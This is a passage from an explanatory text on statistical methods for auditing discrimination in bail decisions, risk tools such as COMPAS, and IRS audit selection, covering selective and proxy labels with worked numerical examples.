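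The outcome test is flawed because it uses the average over everyone released, while a judge's standard is the highest risk the judge will accept. Suppose a judge releases all defendants with a risk of 40% or less. Among 100 people released in group A, 80 have a risk of 10% and 20 have a risk of 40%, so about 16 commit misconduct. Among 100 people released in group B, 40 have a risk of 10% and 60 have a risk of 40%, so about 28 commit misconduct. By the outcome test, the judge was stricter with group A, although the limit was the same for both groups.

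Now suppose the judge is stricter with group B and releases only people with a risk of 30% or less. If 10 of the 100 people released have a risk of 10% and 90 have a risk of 30%, the total is again 28. The outcome test still indicates discrimination against group A, even though group B faces the harsher standard. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes people well below the limit and so differs from the risk at the margin.

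In New York City between 2008 and 2013, 33.2% of released Black defendants and 26.6% of released white defendants committed misconduct. A naive outcome test would indicate that judges favoured Black defendants. But judges released 69.5% of Black defendants and 76.7% of white defendants, so a benchmark test, which compares the rates of favourable decisions, would indicate that they favoured white defendants.

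Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk increases. Under that condition, if both tests indicate discrimination against the same group, that group did face a stricter limit. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. In New York the two tests disagree, so combining them doesn't settle whether there was discrimination.

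The theorem's condition can fail when good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in one group. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and borrowers in the two groups repay at rates of 62% and 67%. Both tests indicate discrimination against the second group, even though the bank applied the same standard to both. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. Their check on the lending data was itself subject to selective labels, however, because they had repayment records only for people who had received loans.

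### Omitted and included variables

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied whether New York judges released white and Black defendants at different rates when the defendants would have behaved the same way. They called such a gap an unwarranted disparity in an earlier version of the article. A plain comparison of release rates can misstate this gap in two ways.

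Omitted-variable bias arises when a comparison leaves out something that affects the decision and differs between the groups. The earlier version, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), illustrates this with a judge who, in both of two groups, releases 80% of the people who would not commit misconduct and 20% of those who would. If 25 out of 100 people in the first group would commit misconduct, the judge releases 60 + 5 = 65. If 75 out of 100 in the second group would, the judge releases 20 + 15 = 35. The release rates differ by 30 percentage points only because the misconduct rates differ, so the unwarranted disparity is zero.

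The obvious remedy, comparing only defendants with similar charges and criminal records, can introduce included-variable bias. This bias arises when a comparison holds constant a factor through which the discrimination works. Suppose a judge is harsher on people charged with possessing crack than on people charged with possessing powder cocaine, although the charge doesn't predict misconduct. If Black defendants are more likely than others to face crack charges, this harshness harms them as a group, but a comparison of defendants with the same charge would miss it.

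### Rescaling the release rates

Ideally, an analyst would hold constant only whether each defendant would commit misconduct if released, but this is unknown for people in detention. Arnold and colleagues' central insight is that, under random assignment, the analyst needs only the average risk of each group, including both released and detained members, and not the outcome for each individual.

For example, suppose a judge hears 1,000 randomly assigned defendants from each of two groups and releases 80% of group A and 70% of group B. Of those released, 20% in A and 25% in B offend or miss court. The true average risks among all defendants are 25% in A and 35% in B.

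| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 700 |
| Released and behaved | 640 | 525 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 160 | 175 |
| All who would behave if released | 750 | 650 |
| All who would commit misconduct if released | 250 | 350 |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Release rate rescaled to an average risk of 30% | 78.9% | 71.5% |

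The judge released 640 of the 750 people in group A who would behave, or 85.3%, and the other rates are calculated the same way. People in group B are less likely to be released than people in group A, by 4.6 percentage points among those who would behave and 14 points among those who wouldn't. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero.

To get a single figure, Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps, using the overall risk μ as the weight:

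unwarranted disparity = (1 − μ) × gap among those who would behave + μ × gap among those who wouldn't.

With groups of equal size, μ is 30%, and the result is 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 14, or about 7.4 points. So about 7.4 points of the 10-point gap in the judge's release rates remain when comparing people of equal risk. The other 2.6 points are omitted-variable bias.

The same calculation can be done by reweighting the people released. Each person who behaved counts as (1 − μ)/(1 − μ₍g₎) people, and each person who didn't counts as μ/μ₍g₎, where μ₍g₎ is the average risk of that person's group. In group B the weights are 1.08 and 0.86. With these weights, the 700 people released count as 715, the number the judge would have released at the same two rates if group B's average risk were 30%.

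The result depends on the average risks, which the example assumed. If a judge released everyone and that judge's defendants were a random sample, their misconduct rate would be the average risk. No New York judge released everyone, but some came close. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Misconduct tended to rise with the release rate, as expected if lenient judges release riskier people. The researchers then fitted a curve through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the average risk.

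Random assignment is essential here because a lenient judge might otherwise have safer defendants. New York's courts rotate judges through day and night shifts, and most defendants see a judge shortly after arrest, so a lawyer or police officer has little chance to choose the judge. Economists call this assignment quasi-random because it isn't fully random, so Arnold and colleagues compare judges only after adjusting for the courtroom and the time.

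### What they found in New York

The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges. After adjustment for court and time, white defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be free before trial than Black defendants. The extended curves give an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Rescaling with these figures leaves an unwarranted disparity of 4.2 points, or 62% of the gap. The remaining 2.6 points reflect the difference in risk.

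By the same estimates, 87% of judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year. When Arnold and colleagues also controlled for case characteristics such as criminal history and type of charge, the 4.2-point gap shrank by 17%. They attribute this to included-variable bias, since controlling for those characteristics removes the part of the disparity that operates through them.

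The study estimates the overall disparity more precisely than the gaps in the two error rates behind it. In the preferred version, the gap is 2.7 points among people who would behave and 6.6 points among people who wouldn't. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance error in an estimate, are 3.0 and 3.7 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. The weighted average of the two gaps is 4.2 points, with a standard error of only 0.6. The average is more precise because a mistake about a group's average risk pushes its two release rates in opposite directions, and the effects partly cancel. If group B's true risk in the invented example were 40% instead of 35%, its release rate would rise from 80.8% to 87.5% among people who would behave and fall from 50% to 43.8% among the others. An auditor therefore learns less from this method about whether equalized odds holds,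 and for whom it fails, than the headline figure suggests.

One can also dispute whether all of the 4.2 points should count as discrimination. The measure compares people by what they would do if released, which no judge can know at the hearing. A judge who predicts risk accurately and applies the same risk limit to everyone can still produce an unwarranted disparity. If a group has a higher average risk and the judge can't distinguish well between its members, the harmless ones are more likely to be detained than harmless people in other groups. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

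Arnold and colleagues built a model of judges' decisions to separate statistical discrimination from racial bias, and found both. At the margin of release, white defendants had a 65.1% chance of misconduct and Black defendants 57.6%, which suggests that judges accepted more risk when releasing white defendants. The model also implies that an unwarranted disparity of 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points would remain even if judges had no bias and could predict equally well for both races, solely because average risk differs by race.

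Corbett-Davies and Goel, who want equally risky people to be treated equally, would not call that remainder unfair. Arnold and colleagues count it because, under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal for its effects without proof of intent. They also stress that their measure takes differences in risk as given, even if heavier policing or discrimination in housing and jobs helped create them. An unwarranted disparity of zero would therefore not show that the whole system had treated Black defendants fairly.

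### Testing the assumptions

Judges appear to be assigned almost at random. Arnold and colleagues checked whether lenient judges got different kinds of defendants and found only tiny differences. A formal test did not reject random assignment, though it came fairly close to doing so for Black defendants, with a p-value of 0.10.

The adjustment for court and time is less reliable because it assumes that a given courtroom or month shifts every judge's decisions in the same way. When Arnold and colleagues allowed the shifts to differ by borough and judge, their estimates of the disparity ranged from 2.7 to 4.6 points, with standard errors between 2.1 and 8.2 points. These estimates were fairly close to the original but too imprecise to rule out zero.

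Extending the curves requires a judgement about their shape. Arnold and colleagues tried three shapes. One gave the 4.2 points, and the other two both gave 5.4. They also calculated that if white defendants' average risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' would have to be 51.6% for the disparity to disappear. The simple limits from the start of this section don't exclude that, since they put Black defendants' risk between 23.1% and 53.6%, but it would mean that nearly all the detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

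Data from lenient judges can narrow the limits without extrapolation. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants and 20% of those released commit misconduct, which puts the average risk among all defendants between 14% and 44%. Another judge releases 90%, and 25% of those released commit misconduct, so the limits are 22.5% and 32.5%. If both judges received random samples of the same defendants, the average risk must lie in both ranges, so the lenient judge's narrower range sets the limits. Using New York judges with release rates of about 90%, Arnold and colleagues put the unwarranted disparity between 3.5 and 7.3 percentage points.

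Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, extended this approach using the same New York data. They dropped the curves and kept only the assumptions that assignment was as good as random and that judges affected misconduct only through their release decisions. Their range for the disparity is only moderately wider than the spread of the original estimates, and its confidence interval excludes zero. This is the best evidence that the New York result isn't caused by the extrapolation.

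Their method also doesn't rely on the common assumption in such studies that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in the level of risk at which they detain. Statistical tests reject that assumption for New York. Kolesár and colleagues prove that the assumption wouldn't have narrowed their range anyway, because a detained defendant is already known to commit no pretrial misconduct.

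Limits like these can be useless for other questions. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make the stricter 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10%. The data alone provide no information about how the newly released defendants would behave, because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge had ever released. To get an informative answer, the researchers had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, which they based on panels of judges who had ruled on the same cases.

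The method also needs a single legal aim that everyone agrees on. Arnold and colleagues counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct, but New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The disparity is 5.1 points when only missed court dates count and 5.0 when only new arrests count, so the choice makes little difference. They also report a disparity of 6.8 points for new arrests for violent crime, but its standard error is 14.1 points, so it is no evidence either way.

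If judges had some other legitimate aim, such as preventing the most serious crimes, they might have good reason to treat two defendants with the same risk of misconduct differently. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' risk, and the true unwarranted disparity is larger than the estimate. Records of missed court dates are less prone to this error, so the 5.1-point figure is reassuring.

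### Choosing and updating tools with missing outcomes

A regulator may want to know whether a court could replace its risk tool with a better one. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of tools that no alternative can beat. An alternative beats a tool if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. With selective labels, the accuracy of every tool depends on the same missing outcomes, so an analyst has to make the same assumptions about those outcomes when comparing the current tool with its alternatives.

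Liu and colleagues solve this when accuracy is the share of correct classifications and fairness is demographic parity, which can be measured without knowing outcomes. Their procedure checks whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the current tool on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the detained defendants would have done.

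We can sometimes tell that a change would make a tool more accurate even when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose judges released 95 of 100 defendants of a certain type, and 90 of those released committed no misconduct. A tool that marks this type as dangerous is wrong about at least 90 of the 100, whatever the five detained defendants would have done, so correcting it improves accuracy. The replacement must also keep the groups' flag rates no further apart than before. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real cases.

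Each round of decisions determines which data the next tool is trained on, so missing outcomes can lead to more missing outcomes over time. Many developers fill the gaps with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this distorts comparisons between groups, because the error in each group's average is the share of people rejected (here, detained) multiplied by the average prediction error for those people. Suppose a court detains 20% of group A and 30% of group B, and the predictions overstate the risk of detained people by 10 points in both groups. Group A's estimated risk is then 2 points too high and group B's is 3 points too high, so equal prediction errors create a false gap of one point. Errors can also hide a real gap, and a program trained to minimize the measured disparity may do so through these errors, without reducing the real disparity.

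To prevent this, Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning program that limits both the measured disparity and the likely error from the filled-in outcomes. Its objective also favors accepting some people of kinds it would otherwise reject, so that their outcomes can be observed. In simulations based partly on real data, it did about as well as a program with access to every true outcome. Such experiments cost a lender some money, but a court would have to release defendants whom the program would otherwise detain, at some risk to the public.

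### Why the method does not carry over to asylum

Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could work for police officers, loan officers and officials who decide on government benefits. The method requires quasi-random assignment and a known aim that is measurable among the people selected. American asylum cases can meet the first requirement, as they did in the courts that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues studied.

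Asylum decisions fail the requirement about the aim. If a bail judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in each group would show that group's average risk. Granting every asylum claim would not provide a comparable measure, because no later event shows which successful applicants had a well-founded fear of persecution. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of the misconduct rate to plot against the grant rate, so they have no curve that they could extend to the point where every claim is granted.

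Suppose judges grant 60% of asylum claims from one nationality and 40% from another. The whole difference could be warranted if 60% and 40% of the applicants are entitled to asylum, but at least some of it is unwarranted if half of each group is entitled. The outcomes of released defendants narrow the possibilities for bail, but asylum decisions have no such outcomes, whether claims are granted or refused. The share of valid claims could therefore be anything from zero to 100% in both groups. Randomly assigning cases to judges can still show that judges disagree, but it can't separate unequal treatment from differences in the share of valid claims.

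A welfare office can collect the missing data by investigating a random sample of unflagged claimants, much as some tax authorities audit random returns. An asylum authority can also sample its files at random, but somebody then has to decide those cases again, which produces a second legal opinion rather than an observed outcome.

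## Outcomes that stand in for the legal question: arrests and tax audits

Bail records lack outcomes for the people whom judges detained. Other records have an outcome for everyone, but not the one that matters. A court wants to know who will commit an offence, but police files show whom officers arrested. An arrest is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the outcome of interest. Proxy labels can do more damage than missing ones because an analyst can calculate every metric from them without seeing anything odd in the results.

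### Wrong labels and matching rates

In the earlier example of an invented welfare office, the tool flags 400 of the 1,000 claimants in group B, and the office's records list 320 of those 400 as ineligible. Suppose 100 of the 320 were actually eligible, and the office recorded them as ineligible perhaps because they never answered its letters.

| Group B | By the records | In truth |
|---|---|---|
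| Flagged and ineligible | 320 | 220 |
| Flagged and eligible | 80 | 180 |
| Not flagged and ineligible | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged and eligible | 520 | 520 |
| Precision | 80% | 55% |
| Recall | 80% | 73.3% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Flag rate | 40% | 40% |

If the records for group A are right, precision and recall for that group are both 80%. The office would report predictive parity and equal opportunity, although neither holds. Of these measures, only the flag rate is unaffected. The records also put group B's base rate at 40% when it is 30%, so a new tool trained on them will overestimate the group's risk.

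### Arrests and hidden reoffenders

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used new arrests to measure reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how much arrests would have to differ from actual offending to change the conclusions. They used a sensitivity analysis, which assumes a certain amount of error in the labels, rather than estimating it, and works out which results remain possible.

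They make two assumptions that simplify the algebra but that they call implausible in practice. The first is that police never arrest a defendant who hasn't reoffended, so the only errors are hidden reoffenders, people who committed a new offence without being caught. The second is that the record is complete for black defendants, so all the hidden reoffenders are white. The second assumption can also be read more loosely, to mean that white defendants have more hidden reoffenders than black defendants and the analysis covers the excess. A supplement extends the results to errors in both groups.

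Let α be the hidden reoffenders as a share of all white defendants. Each of them is in the wrong cell of the confusion matrix. A hidden reoffender with a higher-risk score looks like a false positive but is a true positive, and one with a low-risk score looks like a true negative but is a false negative. The arrest record doesn't show how they divide between the two cells, so it gives only limits for the true rates. If TP, FP, TN and FN are the recorded shares of the group in each cell, the limits are

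(FP − α)/(FP + TN − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP/(FP + TN − α)

FN/(FN + TP + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + α)/(FN + TP + α)

TP/(TP + FP) ≤ true precision ≤ (TP + α)/(TP + FP).

Each limit is the result of putting all the hidden reoffenders on one side, either all with higher-risk scores or all with low ones.

### COMPAS if offence rates were equal

Setting α to 0.12 raises white defendants' base rate from 39% to 51%, the same as black defendants'. Fogliato and colleagues found that the disparities in COMPAS error rates then grow for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders. If the error rates differed only because the base rates do, as in a popular reading of the impossibility theorems, the disparities should close.

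In ProPublica's table, an α of 0.12 amounts to about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants. The formulas then give these rates:

| Hidden white reoffenders with a higher-risk score | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 294 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| 69 of 294 | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| 154 of 294 | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All 294 | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| White defendants by the arrest record | 23% | 48% | 59% |
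| Black defendants by the arrest record | 45% | 28% | 63% |

If 69 of the hidden reoffenders have higher-risk scores, the share with such scores is the same as among white defendants with no new arrest (23%). If 154 do, it is the same as among white defendants with a new arrest (52%). Between those numbers, both error gaps are wider than ProPublica reported. Below 69, the gap in false positive rates is narrower than reported, and above 154, the gap in false negative rates is narrower, so the two gaps can't both narrow. Neither gap can close, because the white false positive rate can't exceed 29% and the white false negative rate can't fall below 37%.

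The hidden reoffenders also weaken Northpointe's defence. Precision is equal in the two groups if about 33 of them have higher-risk scores. If 154 do, a higher-risk score would be right for 77% of the white defendants who get one and 63% of the black defendants who do, so COMPAS would fail predictive parity too.

This is a good argument against blaming the error gaps on base rates alone, but it isn't evidence that COMPAS was more unequal than ProPublica thought, because nobody has shown that the two groups offend at equal rates.

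Findings of good calibration are even more fragile. COMPAS passes a standard test based on arrest records, because race has no statistically significant relation to rearrest among people with the same score. Fogliato and colleagues found that it might fail this test with an α of only 0.04, and that at about 0.07 it fails however the hidden reoffenders are distributed. In a second test, which compares the groups at each score, 20 hidden reoffenders are enough to make COMPAS fail if all of them have a score of 8. If they are spread more plausibly, so that no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score are hidden, it takes 30.

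Another accuracy measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Based on arrest records, it is about 69% in both groups. With an α of 0.12, it could be anywhere from 51% (almost useless) to 84% (very good) for white defendants.

Label error can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. The miscalibration would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. That is only 6.9% of white reoffenders, so a modest difference in policing could explain the whole result.

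### How many offenders the arrest record misses

Estimating the size of the error from arrest data requires strong assumptions. Fogliato and colleagues tried two in their supplement. The first is that some kind of defendant is certain to reoffend. If police arrest only 85% of that kind, then 15% of reoffenders are missing from the arrest data. Using this assumption, they estimated that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders were missing, depending on the statistical model. The second assumption is that a defendant's recorded features fully determine whether he reoffends, and it raised the estimate to about 55%. The researchers trust neither set of figures because the assumptions are unlikely to hold.

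Outside evidence on who escapes arrest differs from crime to crime. For drug crimes, it fits the assumption that hidden reoffenders are mostly white. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

The pattern is different for violent crime. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) combines police records with a national survey in which people report crimes against them and whether the police found out. If police learn of half the robberies of a certain kind, the method counts each recorded one as two. By this estimate, police learn of roughly one violent offence in two, and one in five ends in an arrest. Offences by white people led to arrest somewhat more often than offences by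 black people, but the difference was small for comparable crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) also reports higher arrest rates for white offenders in assaults and robberies, and similar rates in murder and forcible rape once the state is held constant. It warns that tools may badly underestimate the risk posed by some other groups, such as sex offenders.

These figures make it hard to assume that the record for black defendants is complete. If each violent offence carries a one-in-five chance of arrest, independently of the others, someone who commits one offence escapes arrest 80% of the time and someone who commits five escapes 33% of the time. Both groups must then have many hidden reoffenders, and hidden violent reoffenders could be more common among black defendants. The COMPAS label combines violent crime with drug and other offences, so an α of 0.12 is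 a useful test case but not an estimate.

### Changing the assumptions

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that calculates such limits for many combinations of metric, data error and assumption. The software reproduces the COMPAS limits and also handles the reverse case, in which every real reoffender is arrested and some arrests are mistaken. The paper also shows how much the limits depend on whether the chance of arrest is related to the score. If police catch a random sample of each group's reoffenders, hidden reoffenders have the same scores as recorded ones, so the true false negative rate equals the recorded one. For an α of 0.12, only the row with 154 then remains.

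Police may watch people with long criminal records more closely, and those people also tend to have high scores. Unrecorded reoffenders would then have lower scores on average than recorded ones, so that way of turning wide limits into a single figure could give the wrong number. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that an analyst can see which later assumption produced the result.

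They also ran their software on 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods, and judged that 69% of them have proxy labels. When they allowed for errors in the data, demographic parity held up best and predictive parity worst. On one dataset, the possible gap in equalized odds reached its maximum when they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. These limits describe the worst case, so they don't show that real errors do this much harm, but they do show that a reported gap of zero can be very weak evidence of fairness.

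Adjusting a tool to satisfy a fairness metric doesn't help if the adjustment uses the same bad labels. In simulations by Baumann, imposing a metric that depended on a biased label did not equalize the rates for the true outcome. Demographic parity removed the disparities in one version of the simulations, but only because the simulated bias was particularly simple.

How much harm bad labels do in training depends on the rest of the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which deliberately corrupted labels caused more unfairness when the other features revealed a person's group, since a program can then learn to associate the label with the group. On the COMPAS data, where the features only weakly predict the group, even the heaviest corruption made no statistically significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring for people who build tools,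 but an audit that uses bad labels still compares the tool's output with wrong answers.

### Tax audits and the missing race data

Tax authorities can measure violations far better than police can. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024) examines how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whom to audit. It uses about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the results of some 780,000 ordinary audits, and nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of returns that the IRS picked at random for research. Examiners check these randomly picked returns almost line by line.

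The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They started from the Black share of the population, 12.2%, or odds of about 0.14 to 1. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common, and living in that neighbourhood four times as common. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 gives about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. The multiplication assumes that the three clues are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

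Turning these probabilities into audit rates introduces more errors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains how estimated race can distort a discrimination analysis even when the estimates look accurate for individuals. Elzayn and colleagues dealt with this by using two methods that err in opposite directions.

Two hypothetical areas have 10,000 taxpayers each. In the first, 20% are Black, and the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of the others. In the second, 80% are Black, and the rates are 3.5% and 1.5%. Across both areas, the IRS audits 3.4% of Black taxpayers and 1.1% of the others, a gap of 2.3 points. An analyst without race data sees only the areas' overall audit rates, 1.4% and 3.1%.

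The probabilistic method counts each taxpayer in the first area as 0.2 of a Black taxpayer and 0.8 of a non-Black one, and reverses those weights in the second. It estimates audit rates of 2.76% for Black taxpayers and 1.74% for non-Black taxpayers. This gap of 1.0 point is too small because the method treats everyone in an area as equally likely to be audited. The linear method fits a straight line to the areas' audit rates, which rise by 1.7 points as the Black share goes from 20% to 80%. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives a gap of 2.8 points, which is too large because half a point of the 1.7-point rise comes from the area and not from race. The true gap lies between the two estimates.

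Elzayn and colleagues prove when this works. Let Y be 1 for an audited return, B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and b the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. If D is the true gap and the probabilities are accurate, then in a large sample

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)]/Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]/Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, Black taxpayers face more audits. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the estimates. The main reason to trust the study's range is a check of both covariances on about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers could match to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both were positive for taxpayers as a whole,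 and matches in six other states gave similar results.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about half a percent of all returns.

In the study's main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the gap came from unequal audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends mainly on income and number of children. By the probabilistic method, those rates were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants much more than other taxpayers. Software selects most of the EITC returns that are audited, and it has no information on race, so the researchers looked for the cause in what the software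 was designed to find.

### Credits or total tax

Ordinary audits reveal errors only on returns the IRS chose to audit, the same selective-labels problem as in bail. The random audits solve this problem by showing how common each kind of error is among all claimants. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants, and 20% of those it audits underreported their tax by a certain amount. If the random audits show that 10% of all Black claimants underreported by that amount, then the IRS audits 3% × 20%/10% = 6% of the Black claimants who did so. Elzayn and colleagues calculated these rates at each level of underreporting and found that they were always higher for Black claimants than for other claimants, so differences in how much tax people underreported couldn't explain the disparity.

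They then treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a small population with known answers and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Some simulated rules used the actual errors on each return, while others used errors predicted from information available to the IRS.

| Returns chosen for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
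|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing an audit rule's target from overclaimed credits to total underpaid tax reverses the disparity. Suppose an aunt receives $5,000 too much by claiming credits for a nephew who didn't live with her for enough of the year. A contractor hides most of his business income and underpays by $20,000, including $3,000 in credits he got because his reported income was low. Ranking the two by overclaimed credits puts the aunt first, but ranking them by total underpaid tax puts the contractor first. The tax underpaid on hidden income can exceed any overclaimed credit because credits have a maximum.

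The random audits found wrongly claimed dependents on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that family structure and the law both contribute. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Very large amounts of hidden business income were more common among other claimants, about 0.2% of whom were in the top 1% of such cases, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants. These figures are probabilistic estimates, and the linear method shows the same pattern.

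The total-tax rule would also find more money. With predicted errors, the average audited return would have $10,164 of underreported tax under the total-tax rule and $5,952 under the credit rule. But audits under the total-tax rule would cost more. The IRS spends about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and about $23 to audit other EITC returns, since most of those cheaper audits consist of letters asking for documents. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, though in the short run the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns.

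The IRS keeps its selection formulas confidential, so the simulations are not proof of what drove its choices. But the agency says publicly that its main EITC program looks for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated rule that predicts overclaimed credits produces audit rates close to the actual ones. The choice of target is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the gap.

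### Mismeasured facts and contested targets

Arrest records are an inaccurate measure of offending because some offenders are never arrested. Everyone in the COMPAS dispute could agree that new offences are what matters, and a complete record of them would then settle how often the tool was wrong. The random tax audits come close to such a record for EITC claimants, since the underreporting that examiners miss is mainly among the very rich. But even with the facts largely known, people can still disagree over whether the IRS should pursue overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax.

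An analyst can't choose between these targets using error metrics. In the simulations, both rules with perfect knowledge audited only people who had underreported. Their false positive and false discovery rates were zero in both groups, so they satisfied predictive parity. But one rule audited Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of other claimants, and the second audited them at less than half the rate of other claimants. Recall can differ between the groups, but an analyst must decide which violation counts before calculating it.

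The tax case does involve some ordinary measurement error. If the IRS knew exactly how much each taxpayer had overclaimed in credits, the gap in audit rates would be 1.08 percentage points. Using predictions instead raises the gap to 1.75 points, near the actual 1.96. The extra disparity probably comes partly from missing data, since birth records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

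Ordinary audits also produce proxy labels. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) reports that when a taxpayer doesn't reply before a refund is due, the IRS withholds the money and counts the audit as having found an error. Between 25% and 36% of audits from the main EITC selection program ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond, although officials estimated that counting non-replies as errors overstated noncompliance to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers. An analyst who used these audit results as ground truth would partly be measuring whether taxpayers replied to the IRS.

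### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It began using a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and moved many examiners to other work. The division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. According to an advisory subcommittee's letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), the IRS had also been taking fixed numbers of returns from some categories, and now picks the most productive cases as returns come in.

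An even cut in audits narrows the gap between two groups' audit rates but leaves the ratio unchanged. If the IRS had spread a 53% cut evenly over the 2014 audits, the rates for Black and other EITC claimants would have fallen from 3.00% and 1.04% to about 1.41% and 0.49%. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited. To change that ratio, the IRS would have to change how it selects returns.

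The agency planned two pilots of new selection models. One uses machine learning to identify people who claim credits they don't qualify for, including those who claim the wrong children. This model could reduce prediction errors but keeps the old target. The other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues recommended. Neither had produced results when TIGTA reported in May 2025, and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

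The IRS is still under pressure to police tax credits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper share of refundable-credit payments rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fall mostly on taxpayers at the two ends of the income scale. Congress writes the eligibility rules and requires the IRS to measure improper payments, but Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress doesn't require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other violations.

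IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group. To apply that standard, the IRS has to decide whether the aunt's $5,000 and the contractor's $20,000 are similar levels, and whether to count his hidden income or only his $3,000 in credits.

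## Past rulings used as the answer key: refugee and human rights cases

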